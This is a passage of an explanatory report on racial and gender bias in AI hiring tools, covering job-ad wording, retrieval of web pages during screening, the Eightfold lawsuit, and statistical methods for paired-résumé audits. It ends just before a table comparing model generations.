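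In similarity ranking, a résumé's score depends as much on the advertisement as on the résumé. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 advertisements with competitive words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and 20 with cooperative words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Using the Word Embedding Association Test, they found that the competitive advertisements were closer than the cooperative ones to male words such as "he" and "son" in both embedding models, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45.

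For a competitively worded advertisement, a hiring system could therefore rank a résumé that says "competed" above one that says "cared", even if neither includes a name. Kitahara and Yamaguchi didn't test this. Their two sets of advertisements were also for different jobs, such as senior sales strategist and patient care coordinator, so the embeddings may reflect the jobs as well as the style.

They also gave the advertisements to six open-weight chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate identified as a man or a woman. Ratings for women averaged 6.72 for competitive advertisements and 7.53 for cooperative ones, while ratings for men averaged 6.85 and 7.11. Men and women received similar ratings with competitive wording, but cooperative wording raised women's ratings more than men's.

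For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 pairs of advertisements with the same job titles. One version in each pair was inclusive, with phrases such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome". The other used coded wording such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which sounds neutral but can favour people who resemble the existing staff. These are the average recommendation scores:

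| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Coded wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for non-white candidates. Non-white candidates' scores did fall further, but they had started higher, and white candidates still had the lowest average under coded wording. With that wording, only Mistral rated non-white candidates below white ones, by 1.27 points.

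The experiment had no neutral advertisement for comparison, so it can't separate how much the coded wording lowered the scores from how much the inclusive wording raised them. An advertisement that openly welcomes underrepresented groups gives a model an obvious reason to recommend the job to them.

When the models played job seekers and rated their own interest, coded wording produced an average rating of 6.88 for Black job seekers and 7.42 for white ones. Under inclusive wording, the Black job seekers had been slightly more interested. This test simulates who might apply, not whom a hiring tool would choose.

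The candidates in the recommendation experiment had no work history or qualifications, so the models could distinguish them only by race or gender. Kitahara and Yamaguchi expect smaller effects with full résumés.

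## Web pages and profiles fetched during screening

Some hiring tools look up web pages while they assess an applicant, so the assessment can depend on more than the résumé and the job advertisement. A fetched page becomes part of the prompt, and the model can take a claim about the applicant directly from it.

### How retrieval works

In retrieval-augmented generation, software first splits the documents in a collection into short passages, then computes and stores an embedding for each one. When a question comes in, a search component, the retriever, computes an embedding for the question and picks the few passages with the closest embeddings, much as similarity ranking picks résumés. Other retrievers look for passages that share words with the question. The software adds the chosen passages to the prompt along with the question, and a language model, the generator, writes the answer.

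Suppose Dana Reyes applies to be a site manager at a construction company, and the recruiter asks an AI assistant with web access whether she is worth interviewing. The assistant searches for what makes a good site manager and then for Reyes's name. The first search returns three trade-magazine articles, two of which describe a manager who keeps "his" crew in line. The second returns a news item about a school she built and a forum thread in which a subcontractor accuses a different Dana Reyes of not paying. The assistant reads these five texts along with the résumé and advises against an interview, citing doubts about her authority and finances.

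*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) identifies three points where bias can enter such a system: the document collection, the retriever and the generator. All three could have contributed here. The collection is the web, and if most articles about site managers describe men, most of the articles a search finds probably will too. The retriever could make this worse if its embeddings place "site manager" closer to articles about men than to equally relevant articles about women. The generator could then write that nothing on Reyes's résumé shows she can keep a crew in line, when it would have assumed that a man could.

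Unlike the forum thread, the articles about the job could affect every woman who applies for it.

### Experiments with and without retrieval

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the collection itself contains prejudiced text. They gathered 64,142 sentences from nine datasets built to study stereotypes, and treated each sentence as a separate document. The sentences came in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men, so the researchers could make one collection of stereotypes, one of reversed stereotypes and one of both.

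Sixteen models answered multiple-choice questions, first without any documents and then with ten documents from one of the collections. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't settle it, so the right answer is "unknown". For questions like this, the bias score is:

score = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers

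A model scores 10 if it gives the stereotyped answer to 20 of 100 questions, the opposite answer to 10 and "unknown" to the other 70.

On the gender questions, the stereotyped collection raised the score of all 16 models, by 8.4 points on average. GPT-3.5 went from 5.2 to 14.5, and the largest post-trained Qwen model went from −0.5, almost exactly neutral, to 12.2. For ten of the 16 models, the confidence intervals with and without the documents didn't overlap. The reversed stereotypes lowered the score of 13 models. A good result for a model tested alone therefore doesn't guarantee one when a system gives it documents.

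For most models, the documents mattered much less when the question itself supplied the answer. This is mildly reassuring for hiring, because a résumé answers some questions, such as whether Reyes holds a safety certificate. But it rarely answers others that recruiters care about, such as whether a crew will respect her. On those questions, the fetched articles can influence the model more.

With the mixed collection, the result depended on the retriever. With the standard embedding search, gender scores rose in eight models and fell in the other eight, and the average hardly changed, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval consistently amplifies bias. Two other retrievers raised the score in all five models tested with them. One of these, which matches words instead of embeddings, raised GPT-3.5's score to 17.4, more than the stereotyped collection had, even though only 46%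 of the documents it fetched were stereotyped.

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, used ordinary text instead. Their collections were a set of Wikipedia articles and a random 0.5% of C4, the filtered web corpus, both cut into passages of about 250 words. The model received the five closest passages and a sentence with a gap, such as "Julius had experience with rescuing BLANK in distress", and had to choose between "men" and "women". The score compares the probabilities of the two words:

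score = log P(stereotyped word) − log P(other word), or 0 if this is negative

With natural logarithms, a score of 2.72 means that the stereotyped word is about 15 times as probable as the other, and 2.33 means about 10 times. These are the overall scores on the main test set, which covers ten kinds of bias:

| Model and method | No retrieval | Wikipedia passages | Web passages |
|---|---|---|---|
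| Llama 3 8B, direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Llama 3 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |
| Mistral 7B, direct answer | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.56 |

Retrieval reduced Llama 3's overall bias when the model answered directly. Its gender score fell from 2.11 to 1.66 with either collection, and its race score fell from 2.74 to about 2.5. Two other tests, based on sentences and conversational replies that the models wrote, also showed less bias with retrieval. But on the main test set, Mistral became slightly more biased, including on gender and race. Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment once and give no margins of error, so the small rise for Mistral and some of the falls for Llama 3 could be noise.

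Asking Llama 3 to reason step by step made almost no difference to the score without retrieval, but raised it well above the starting point with retrieval. Parihar and Cheng suggest that giving reasons leads the model to justify stereotyped assumptions. This seems plausible because the prompt told the model to explain its choice and cite the passages, but five passages will seldom show whom Julius rescued. A model that has to give a reason anyway may fall back on a stereotype. The written reasoning did seem to affect the answers, because when the researchers cut it short and asked for an immediate answer, the model gave the same answer as before only 60% of the time.

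### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the documents each team used. Zhang and colleagues gave models sentences that other researchers had written or collected as examples of stereotypes, including some from the same sources as the test questions. Parihar and Cheng object that real systems retrieve longer and richer passages. Most of their own passages presumably had little to do with the stereotype being tested, and a page or two of loosely related text may simply make a model less sure of either word.

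The scores also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues subtract counter-stereotyped answers from stereotyped ones, so the two can cancel out. Parihar and Cheng count every counter-stereotyped preference as zero, so a model that strongly preferred the stereotyped word in half the sentences and the other word in the rest would still get a high score. Anything that weakened all the model's preferences would lower that score, so some of the reported fall in bias may be a fall in confidence. Parihar and Cheng also make the model choose between two words, while Zhang and colleagues let it answer that it doesn't know.

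The papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. Heavily stereotyped documents make models more biased, while ordinary or mixed ones can raise or lower measured bias. A search for what makes a good site manager would return articles that are more relevant than random Wikipedia passages and much less prejudiced than a list of stereotypes.

Neither study tests hiring or looks at pages about a named person. Both use questions that give almost no information about the people in them.

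### Profiles assembled from public sources

A hiring tool can also add outside information to an applicant's profile and score the result, without a language model reading web pages during each assessment. A lawsuit filed in January 2026 accuses Eightfold AI of doing this without telling applicants. The Californian company supplies hiring software to Microsoft, PayPal and others. Erin Kistler, one of the two plaintiffs, has 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior jobs at PayPal through Eightfold's software in December 2025 and got no interview.

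Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, allege that Eightfold combines an applicant's résumé with public material about their career, such as blogs, publications and conference records. It then allegedly adds data on comparable workers and its own predictions about the applicant's personality and future. For this they cite Eightfold's marketing and privacy policy, which name LinkedIn and the code-sharing site GitHub as sources. They also allege that the company collects social media profiles, location data and records of people's online activity. The complaint describes what Eightfold gathered about Kistler only "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

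The software gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. According to the complaint, which draws on a post by an Eightfold engineer, the software first uses embeddings to compare the applicant's profile with the job. It then calculates more specific features, such as overlap in skills, fit of job titles and seniority, and similarity to the hiring manager and to people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes combines these features into the score. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates.

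Eightfold denies the allegations. "We do not scrape social media and the like," its spokesperson Kurt Foeller told Fortune (2026), adding that the tool uses data candidates intentionally share or customers provide. The company doesn't dispute that it scores applicants from 0 to 5.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. People share their LinkedIn profiles intentionally, though not necessarily with this employer. Eightfold could also train its models on public career data without adding anything from the web to a particular applicant's profile. A false claim about Reyes could directly affect her score only if the software added it to her own profile.

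The suit is about disclosure and correction, not racial or gender bias. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold's reports are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law best known for regulating credit reports. If they are right, employers would have to tell applicants about the report and get their permission, then give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also dispute errors. As the National Law Review points out, this argument doesn't require proof that the algorithm was biased.

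The case has since moved from a Californian state court to a federal one. It was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). By then Eightfold had asked the court to dismiss it. The company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In another brief supporting dismissal, filed in July, the company denies compiling dossiers on applicants from third-party sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The plaintiffs had cited 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that supported their reading of the law, but the bureau has withdrawn it, according to the CHRO Association's *What CHROs Need to Know About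 the Eightfold AI Lawsuit*.

### How a profile could disadvantage someone

Neither the lawsuit nor the two experiments shows that information gathered from the web makes hiring less fair to women or ethnic minorities. It could do so in several ways, but these are inferences.

Some people have much larger public records than others. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would each score 3.5 out of 5 on their résumés alone, a public record of good work adds half a point, and the recruiter interviews everyone who scores at least 4. If 60 of the men and 40 of the women have such a record, 60 men and 40 women get interviews, although their résumés were equally good. The gap in public records might have nothing to do with ability. Someone who stopped posting after being harassed would have a thinner record, and so would someone whose earlier work appears under a surname she gave up when she married.

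A search by name can also find the wrong person, as it did with Dana Reyes. Such mistakes would be more common in communities where many people share a few surnames. The applicant would have no reason to suspect a mix-up unless the employer showed her the page.

If people on a message board have spent months attacking a woman by name, their posts may be the closest match to a search for her because they mention her so often. Nikolaev and Mattheis found pages from one such board in Dolma, so crawlers do reach them. A post-trained model might disregard a post full of slurs, but a calmly worded claim that she is dishonest or hard to work with seems more likely to influence it.

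Fetched pages can also reveal the race and gender that an employer has tried to hide. An assistant needs a name to search for a person, so deleting the name from the résumé is pointless if the software still passes it to the search engine. Even a complimentary news item about Reyes would probably show her gender by calling her "she".

### Controls on fetched content

The simplest control is to stop the tool searching the open web for applicants' names. An employer can instead give it a short list of approved sources, such as the application itself and the official register of a licence the job requires. When the tool does look someone up, it should match a second detail besides the name, such as a licence number or a past employer, before it adds anything to the profile. People who know the job can also write the criteria for a good site manager once, and the tool can use that text for every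 applicant instead of searching for criteria.

A source's good reputation isn't enough to prevent bias. Parihar and Cheng got similar results from Wikipedia and from a random sample of web pages, whether bias fell or rose. Removing documents on a sensitive topic may not be enough either, because Zhang and colleagues report that retrieval could increase one kind of bias even when the documents concerned another kind. Checking whether a document answers the question evidently doesn't remove its prejudice. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that discards documents it judges to be incorrect and searches again. With the stereotyped collection, it gave one Qwen model a gender score of 30.0, compared with 24.0 for ordinary retrieval.

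Rewriting the documents worked better. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise them in neutral language before the generator saw them. This cut the gender score from 14.5 to 6.4 when GPT-3.5 was also the generator, and from 24.0 to 18.3 for the same Qwen model. Putting examples of unbiased answers in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score to 25.2. But summaries could backfire with pages about a person. A neutral summary of the forum thread about the other Dana Reyes would drop the insults and keep the accusation, which might then look more credible.

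The tool should log its search terms, the address of each page it fetches, the passages that went into the prompt and the score it then gave. It should save the text as well as the address because the page may have changed by the time anyone complains. With this log, Reyes could point out that the thread is about somebody else, and the employer could find other applicants whose scores relied on the same page.

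To find out whether retrieval adds to a racial or gender gap, an employer can run the same applications with retrieval switched on and off. The measure is the callback gap, the difference in percentage points between the rates at which two groups advance to interview:

effect of retrieval = callback gap with retrieval − callback gap without it

If 30% of men and 29% of women advance without retrieval, and 34% of men and 27% of women advance with it, retrieval has widened the gap from 1 point to 7. A third run with irrelevant passages of the same length would show whether the content matters or any extra text has the same effect. Each run should use the employer's usual reasoning setting, because Parihar and Cheng found that retrieval lowered Llama 3's bias in one setting and raised it in the other.

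Tests for bias in hiring systems often use invented applicants, who have no web pages. A live web search for one of them will find nothing or strangers with the same name. The tester therefore has to write pages for each applicant, identical across applicants except for the signal of race or gender, and have the tool search those instead of the web.

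## How to test a hiring system for racial and gender bias

The usual way to test a hiring tool for racial or gender bias is the paired-résumé test. Testers submit two résumés that are identical except for a signal of race or gender, then compare the decisions. They use invented applicants because real ones always differ in other ways too.

### Field experiments on employers

Researchers developed this approach to study human employers. Economists who compare the jobs and pay of Black and white workers can't see everything an employer saw, so a gap might reflect some difference missing from their data. Other researchers sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but two actors are never quite alike, and the actors knew what the study was about. With résumés, a researcher can change only the name. British researchers were already testing employers by post around 1970.

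The best-known experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They chose names much more common among either Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many of those people did not identify the names as Black, although the records showed them to be distinctively so.

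Most employers received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé chosen at random got a Black name and the other got a white name. This randomisation made the two groups of résumés alike on average. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name increased callbacks by about as much as eight extra years of experience.

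A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but only 0.5 points for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A test that uses résumés of only one quality level could miss a pattern like this.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 very large companies, with up to 125 entry-level jobs per company and four pairs of applications per job. Black names lowered the chance of hearing back within 30 days by 2.1 points. (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives the figure as 1.6 points, so whether a model looks worse than human employers can depend on which number it is compared with.)

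Because Kline and colleagues tested each company many times, they could also look for discrimination at individual companies. They identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, and expected no more than 5% of those to be wrongly identified. Men and women heard back equally often on average, yet some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average gap of zero can therefore hide discrimination at individual companies.

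These experiments measure the effect of a name, which isn't quite the same as the effect of race. Some employers may not notice the name, and many Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black one. A name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this and found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who gave their children that name.

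### Running the test on a model

If a language model keeps no memory between requests, testers can send it the same résumé under different names, with nothing else changed. An employer who received these copies would probably get suspicious.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested a model for hiring bias using about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidates for each vacancy, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. The model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers turned off random variation in the model's answers and excluded any response that contained neither "yes" nor "no".

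The model received the company, job title, location and date of each vacancy, but no list of requirements. Real tools usually receive a full job description, which might reduce the effect of a name. An employer testing its own tool should therefore submit the pairs through the normal application form, so that the test includes the parser, the prompt and the cut-off as well as the model. The employer should also use candidates near the cut-off, since a name is unlikely to change the decision on anyone else.

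### From decisions to numbers

Suppose an employer submits 1,000 pairs to its tool, each with one white name and one Black name, and gets these results:

| | Black-named résumé advances | Black-named résumé rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White-named résumé advances** | 440 | 60 | 500 |
| **White-named résumé rejected** | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| **Total** | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

The formula for the callback gap is:

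callback gap = (share of white-named résumés advanced − share of Black-named résumés advanced) × 100

Here it is 50 − 47, or 3 percentage points. For gender, the tester uses men's and women's names in the same way.

The next step is to check whether chance could explain the gap. In 910 of the pairs, both résumés got the same decision, so these pairs provide no evidence that names matter in either direction. The other 90 pairs do. If names made no difference, about half of those 90 should favour each side. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

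χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named résumé advances, and c is the number in which only the Black-named one does. The 1 is a small correction for using whole numbers. The result is (|60 − 30| − 1)² / 90 = 9.3. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce 9.3 or more only about twice in a thousand tests, so the gap is very probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 percentage points.

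The impact ratio compares the same two rates by division:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most-selected group

In this case the ratio is 47/50, or 0.94. American regulators have traditionally used a threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), enforcement agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a selection method puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The rule remained in the 2024 edition, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the government planned to rescind much of the guidance around it.

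So the tool passes the four-fifths rule by a wide margin even though it treats names differently. The two measures answer different questions. McNemar's test looks for any effect of the name, while the four-fifths rule looks for a large difference in outcomes. The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is, as the field experiments show:

| | White names | Black names | Gap | Impact ratio |
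|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 50% | 47% | 3.0 points | 0.94 |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | about 25% | about 23% | 2.1 points | about 0.92 |

The first two gaps are almost the same size, but only the second fails the rule. The employers in the largest field experiment would pass as a group, even though 23 of them discriminated.

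Real applicants don't come in pairs, so auditors who use real records need another test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact only if the difference in selection rates is also statistically significant. They calculate:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The difference is significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. If the employer had ignored the pairing of its 2,000 résumés, this formula would have given 1.34, and the employer would have concluded that the gap could be chance. Most of the variation in hiring decisions comes from qualifications. Pairing removes that variation, so a much smaller test can detect the effect of a name.

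Testers can also be too confident in their results. A quirk of one vacancy may affect all four pairs written for it, so those pairs aren't four independent pieces of evidence. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* deals with this by repeatedly drawing whole vacancies at random, with all their pairs, and recalculating the gap each time. Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. At the 5% level, a tester who checks 14 unbiased models has about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. Testers usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

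### Tools that rank instead of deciding

A ranking tool produces no "yes" or "no" until someone sets a cut-off, and changing a candidate's name could move them ten places without taking them across it. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose measuring several things together in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. These include the change in a candidate's score, the average number of places moved, how often candidates cross the cut-off, and whether the best-qualified people still rank highest. They also include unqualified candidates, because a signal of race or gender could wrongly raise someone's rank as well as lower it.

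They tried this on 100 invented candidates for five jobs, with signals of gender, age, place of residence, language and disability, but not race. Changes in scores and shortlists were within tolerance for every signal. Some results were borderline for the number of places candidates moved and the quality of the ranking, but one of these was for the neutral résumés, which carried no signal, so a borderline result on a measure like this isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

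Yashwant and colleagues also warn against using the same language model to write the résumés and to score them. The model might give higher scores to its own style, and a tester could mistake this for a reaction to the candidate. Having a model write each version of a résumé separately is also risky, because it may change how qualified the person sounds. Replacing the name in a finished résumé avoids this problem.

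### Order effects and forced choices

Many tests show a model two candidates together and ask which is better. The order of the candidates can create gaps that have nothing to do with race or gender. If a model always picks the first résumé it reads, and the résumé with the white-sounding name comes first in 70 of 100 pairs, white-sounding names will win 70 to 30. Testing every pair in both orders would make this result even. It also shows how often the same candidate wins both times, which is better evidence of a preference than the overall score.

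Forbidding ties can have an even larger effect. Chen and Xiao used nine models to make 41,717 paired comparisons of their de-identified résumés, which contained clues to ethnic background ranging from explicit to subtle. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties. When ties were forbidden, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. They also tended to pick a résumé with a section on community work and interests over the same résumé without it, and this tendency was strongest when the section gave no clue to ethnic background.

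In the forced comparisons against Anglo-Australian candidates, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie, and Chen and Xiao conclude that the test's format had produced it.

Nobody should compare the 0.39 ratio with the four-fifths threshold. When one of two candidates has to win, every win for one group is a loss for the other, so the ratio of their win rates exaggerates small preferences. A group that wins 44% of such comparisons has a ratio below 0.8, and a ratio of 0.39 would mean winning about 28% of them.

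But the result may not be spurious. A model with a faint preference for Anglo-Australian candidates could also rate candidates as equal when ties are allowed, and the preference would show up only when it had to choose. Many hiring tools do have to choose, because they produce ranked lists without ties. The best test therefore uses the same format as the employer's tool and balances the order of candidates. If the tool scores applicants one at a time, a forced comparison doesn't test how the tool is used.

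### Tools that cannot judge résumés

A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would pass every test described so far. Its callback gap would be close to zero and its impact ratio close to 1, but it would be useless for hiring. Testers therefore also need to check validity, meaning whether the tool responds to qualifications and ignores everything else.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight widely used AI platforms in two experiments. The first compared matched résumés that differed in race and gender. The second used résumés from the wrong line of work and résumés with manipulated keywords. Several models that looked relatively unbiased in the first experiment couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience in the second. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality".

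Scores that change for irrelevant reasons are also a warning sign. Webster cites an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two commercial products that predict personality. It found that the résumé's file format could substantially change the results. A tester can check for this by submitting the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text.

Validity is hard to measure with real hiring records because the person an employer chose wasn't necessarily the best candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoid this problem by creating pairs of résumés whose relative quality is known. They start with a job advertisement and a résumé that meets all its requirements. They make a stronger version by adding one to three of the advertisement's preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing one to three required qualifications. For a third kind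 of pair, they reword the résumé without changing its qualifications and add different signals of race and gender to the two versions.

The model can pick either candidate or decline to choose, which gives two scores:

criterion validity = pairs in which the model picks the better candidate / all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = pairs in which the model declines to choose / all equal pairs

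Here are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Picks the better candidate | Declines to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B would look very fair in a test that used only equal candidates, since it almost never picks one over the other. But it often picks neither even when one candidate is clearly better. Gemma 3 identifies better candidates, but it usually picks a winner even when the candidates are equal.

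Every model did worse when the candidates' qualifications were close. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o mini did so 50% to 59% of the time. In most mistakes, the model failed to choose a candidate rather than choosing the weaker one. If these models were forced to rank everyone, they would guess in many of those cases, and a candidate's name could have the most influence on those guesses.

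These scores probably overstate how well the models perform. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of 9 percentage points. The test also defines the better candidate as the one who meets more of the advertised qualifications, with each qualification counted equally. A tool could therefore get a perfect score and still be poor at predicting who will do the job well.

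A tester can combine the two kinds of test by giving the extra qualification to the white-named candidate in half the pairs and to the Black-named candidate in the other half. Suppose the tool picks the better candidate 95% of the time when that person has a white name, but 85% when that person has a Black name. The tool can judge résumés, but Black applicants have to be better to get the same result. Castleman and colleagues measure this as "over-assessment", the rate at which a model fails to prefer the better candidate when the weaker one comes from a particular group.

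### Four million real applications

Invented résumés can show that a name affects a decision, but not how a tool treats real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company let the researchers publish without its approval, which is rare.

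With all positions pooled, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above 0.8. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had also pooled the positions and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio for each position separately, as intended under American guidelines. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants.

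Pooling can hide such differences because they may cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
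| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, against a different group each time, but the total looks perfectly equal.

Testing hundreds of positions separately will also produce some false alarms. The 10.6% figure is already corrected for this, and would be 17.6% otherwise. The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against white applicants after the same correction. The true number of affected positions may be higher, since about 60% of applicants didn't state their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated theirs.

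People often misreport the 26% figure, which is a share of applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI describes it as a share of applicants, as does the headline of Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*. Of the Black applicants, 30.7% applied for at least one affected position. Stanford HAI also writes that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study didn't compare the software with human recruiters doing the same job.

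In the study by Bommasani and colleagues, adverse impact doesn't prove bias, because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Under American law, adverse impact can justify an investigation without such a measure, but it doesn't by itself make a selection method illegal.

In the same records, 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. A test at a single employer would miss this pattern. The same company had screened these applicants every time, usually reusing the same stored results. Bommasani and colleagues ran a similar analysis on data from Kline and colleagues, in which employers made their own decisions, and found that rejections were no more concentrated than expected by chance.

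Pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. The software compared their play with that of at least 50 people already doing the job. It didn't read résumés or learn from web pages, so its disparities must have come from something else, such as the choice of games or of employees used for comparison. The study therefore isn't evidence about web text, but it shows how to audit a hiring tool and that racial gaps can arise without web text.

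### Tracing a gap to the training data

The paired test shows that the name affected the decision, but not whether racist or stereotyped web pages in the pretraining text caused the employer's 3-point gap. The cause could also be the post-training, the employer's past hiring records or the wording of the prompt.

Comparing different models doesn't settle the question either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reasonably suggests that post-training explains why newer models no longer favour white names, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation, because its 14 models come from eight companies and differ in size, training text and post-training all at once. Only one of them dates from 2023.

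The employer can look for the cause of the gap by changing one part of the tool at a time. It could rerun the 1,000 pairs without the fine-tuning on its own hiring records, with a different prompt, or with retrieval switched off. If the gap disappears after a change, that part contributed to it. If the gap remains after all these changes, the underlying model is the most likely cause, but the employer still won't know which stage of the model's training produced the gap.

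Finding which stage of training introduced a bias requires a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions, as OLMo 3's do. A researcher could run the same paired test on the version from each stage. A gap already present after pretraining would suggest that the pretraining text caused it, while a gap that first appeared after fine-tuning would suggest the fine-tuning examples did. The early versions would need a validity test too, since the base models that Wang and colleagues tested chose almost at random.

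An open corpus also lets the researcher search for text that might be responsible for the bias. The researcher could count how often each name appears near words about crime, competence or particular jobs, and then check whether the names with the worst associations also get the fewest callbacks. Writing down the prediction before running the test is important, because with thousands of words to choose from, some will match the callbacks by chance. Even a successful prediction would only show a correlation, since names with bad associations may also be rarer or suggest a different social class.

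The strongest test is an ablation like the one by Trhlik and colleagues, plus a comparison model trained without neutral text about the same people and a final test of the models on paired résumés. But models as small as theirs probably can't judge a résumé, and a model that can is very expensive to train even once.

The test would also have to be large. If removing the text cut the gap from 3 points to 1, comparing two separate tests could reliably distinguish that change from chance with 10,000 pairs in each test, but not with 1,000. More résumés wouldn't reduce the random variation between training runs, however. Yahia and colleagues found that models trained on the same text can differ noticeably in measured bias, so the researcher would need to train several models with the suspected text and several without it.

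A result from an open model wouldn't necessarily apply to a closed one, even if both were trained on many of the same web pages, because developers filter their data and post-train their models differently. The developer of a closed model is better placed to investigate it. If the developer has kept intermediate versions from training, it could run the paired test on each one without retraining, and publish the gaps it finds without releasing the training data.

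## What tests of language models as recruiters have found

Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compares older and newer language models as recruiters. The oldest model favoured white candidates and men, while most of the newer ones slightly favoured Black candidates and women or showed no gap. The study tested all 14 models on 24,024 pairs of white and Black names, and 13 of them also on 48,048 pairs of men's and women's names.

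### A reversal between model generations

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the other models, released between March 2024 and April 2026, significantly favoured white candidates or men.

In the table below, a positive number means the model favoured white candidates or men. Brackets mark gaps that could be due to chance, after correcting for the number of models tested.

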